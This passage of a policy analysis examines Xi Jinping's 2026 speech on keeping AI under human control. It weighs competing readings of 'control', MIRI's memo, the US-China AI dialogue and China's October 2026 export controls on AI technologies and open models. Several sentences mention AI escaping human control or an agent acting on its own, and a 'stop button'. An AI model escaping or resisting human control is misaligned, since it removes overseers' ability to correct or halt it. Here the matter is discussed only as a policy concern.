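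Colville interprets the word "safety" by looking at what testers check. Applying this method to the 2026 speech gives a plausible account of the measures Xi wanted. Sheehan points out that China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with "content risks", along with data, cybersecurity and tampering with models. An official asked to build the system Xi described could start with that document and spend most of the money on preventing forbidden content.

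Censorship is a much poorer explanation of Xi's closing sentence. China had already regulated chatbot output for three years, and the Party does not need faster AI progress as a reason to continue. It is also unclear why Xi would describe censorship to foreign governments as keeping AI under *human* control. China Media Project's argument is strongest as a warning about how officials will carry out the speech, and it was not an analysis of the speech itself.

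The state security minister, Chen Yixin, made the warning more forcefully in September. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarises his article in a Cyberspace Administration magazine. Chen began with political security, writing that hostile forces were using generative AI and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply and on a large scale. He called this a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security".

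Chen then discussed AI tools that find weaknesses in software, foreign intelligence agencies that gather data with AI, and Chinese users who type sensitive information into foreign AI products. The last is a new form of an old procurement worry, since the 2017 definition of "controllable" required that users control their own information. He also complained that some countries restricted access to advanced technology, and he recommended more research into chips and software. He proposed a national platform to supervise AI security through monitoring and early warning.

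The summary does not mention AI escaping human control, although Chen was writing within two months of Xi's speech. The full article may have included it. Chen also had reason to stress counter-espionage and political security because he is responsible for them. His article is good evidence that a senior official could apply Xi's language of monitoring and early warning to dangers in which AI follows hostile people's instructions. It also supports Arcesati's view that several kinds of control coexist in Chinese policy.

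### The speech as an offer to cooperate

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, read the speech as encouraging. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) puts it first in a list of statements meant to show that China wants to coordinate on AI. According to the memo, Xi "warned that AI could escape human control". It quotes his remarks on this risk, his call for a global framework based on consensus, and his list of measures to keep AI under human control.

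MIRI quotes Xi accurately but stops just before his sentence on overstretching national security. A policymaker in Washington would want to know about that sentence, because the United States restricts chip exports to China on national security grounds. Xi did not make cooperation on safety conditional on ending those restrictions, but his negotiators could easily raise the restrictions in the same talks. MIRI also leaves out Xi's first point, a call for faster innovation and wider use of AI across the economy.

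Xi was willing to cooperate, but on a different agenda from MIRI's. He wanted the United Nations to play an important role and countries to align their rules and technical standards. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and welcomed the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. He did not propose limits on AI capabilities or inspections. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, also doubts that Beijing would honour Xi's promise to respect other cultures in the case of Taiwan, which is building its own language model to depend less on Chinese data and models.

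Some of MIRI's older evidence is more specific than the speech. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", which an engineer could test. Zhang compared badly regulated AI to a "runaway wild horse", while Xi in 2026 compared AI to a fine steed that should run both fast and steadily. Both images imply a rider, but Xi's puts more emphasis on speed.

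Actions since then support MIRI's conclusion better than the wording does. CISS, the Tsinghua research centre, records that Xi and Donald Trump agreed in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the two countries set up the dialogue in September, and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI. Such a channel would help if an AI agent got out of control or if hackers used one to attack a power grid, so its existence does not show which danger worries China more.

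### Open models and the export rules of October 2026

Xi's first two points conflict over open models, because a developer can't withdraw a released model that proves dangerous. In his first point, Xi encouraged "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Nine days before the speech, the press reported that Chinese officials were considering limiting foreign access to the country's best models.

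Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies. Two of them said the possible limits covered open as well as closed models. Officials also discussed making leaks of AI technology an offence under national security law and restricting who could invest in AI start-ups. These ideas suggest officials wanted to keep valuable technology in China. The sources said officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos, which is very good at finding software flaws, against Chinese interests.

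Sheehan thought Xi had only restated existing policy, and had expected a stronger endorsement of open source if the leadership was fully committed to it. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban on open models, because the most capable ones can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware and anyone using them to reach a large Chinese audience would have to do so on closely monitored platforms. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests would be more likely to change officials' minds.

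On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Their notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. In the meantime, exporters had to register before selling the listed technologies abroad or licensing them for foreign use, and had to name the recipient, the country, the technology and its purpose.

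The ministry's first stated reason was to ensure that AI technology is 安全可控 ("secure and controllable"). In a published interview, the commerce ministry's spokesperson repeated whole phrases from the second point of Xi's speech, including the aim of keeping AI always under human control. But the spokesperson described a different danger, giving the example of AI that writes and alters malicious code on its own, which terrorists or other hostile groups might obtain and use against critical information infrastructure. The ministry proposed to ban exports of such AI. It also spoke of the risk of 技术失控和不当扩散 ("technology getting out of control and spreading improperly"). Here "loss of control" seems to mean that the wrong people acquire the technology.

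The proposal treats a model with restricted technology differently depending on how it reaches foreign users:

| What the Chinese company does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Offers the model through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not a technology export |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Export that needs a licence |
| Installs it on the company's own cloud servers abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
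| Publishes it as open source | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

The spokesperson explained the third row by saying that the risks there are "relatively controllable" (相对可控). The model is just as capable and just as likely to misbehave on the company's own servers as on a customer's. "Controllable" here refers to who possesses the technology, since a Chinese company that keeps the model on its own servers still holds it and can withdraw it.

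The lenient treatment of open source fits neither this idea of control nor the system-control reading, because nobody can reverse publication. The ministry said it made the exemption to encourage open source and cooperation, which was Xi's first point. It therefore mostly chose openness over control, but even an automatic licence gives officials a record of each release and a procedure they could tighten later.

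Early practice was also lenient. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October to release models openly and license them abroad. The news came from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account's assurance that AI companies could continue their commercial efforts "as usual".

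The rules give China the kind of leverage over foreign users that it had long feared other countries would have over it. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees the popularity of Chinese open models as a chance to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack". Beijing could not take away an open model that a hospital in Brazil had already downloaded, but if the hospital paid a Chinese company to install a restricted model, it would depend on Beijing to license the next version. The commerce ministry says its controls target no country and follow international practice, but the hospital would still have to consider that politics might interrupt its supply. Under China's own 2018 standard for "secure and controllable" products, an evaluator would count that risk against the supplier.
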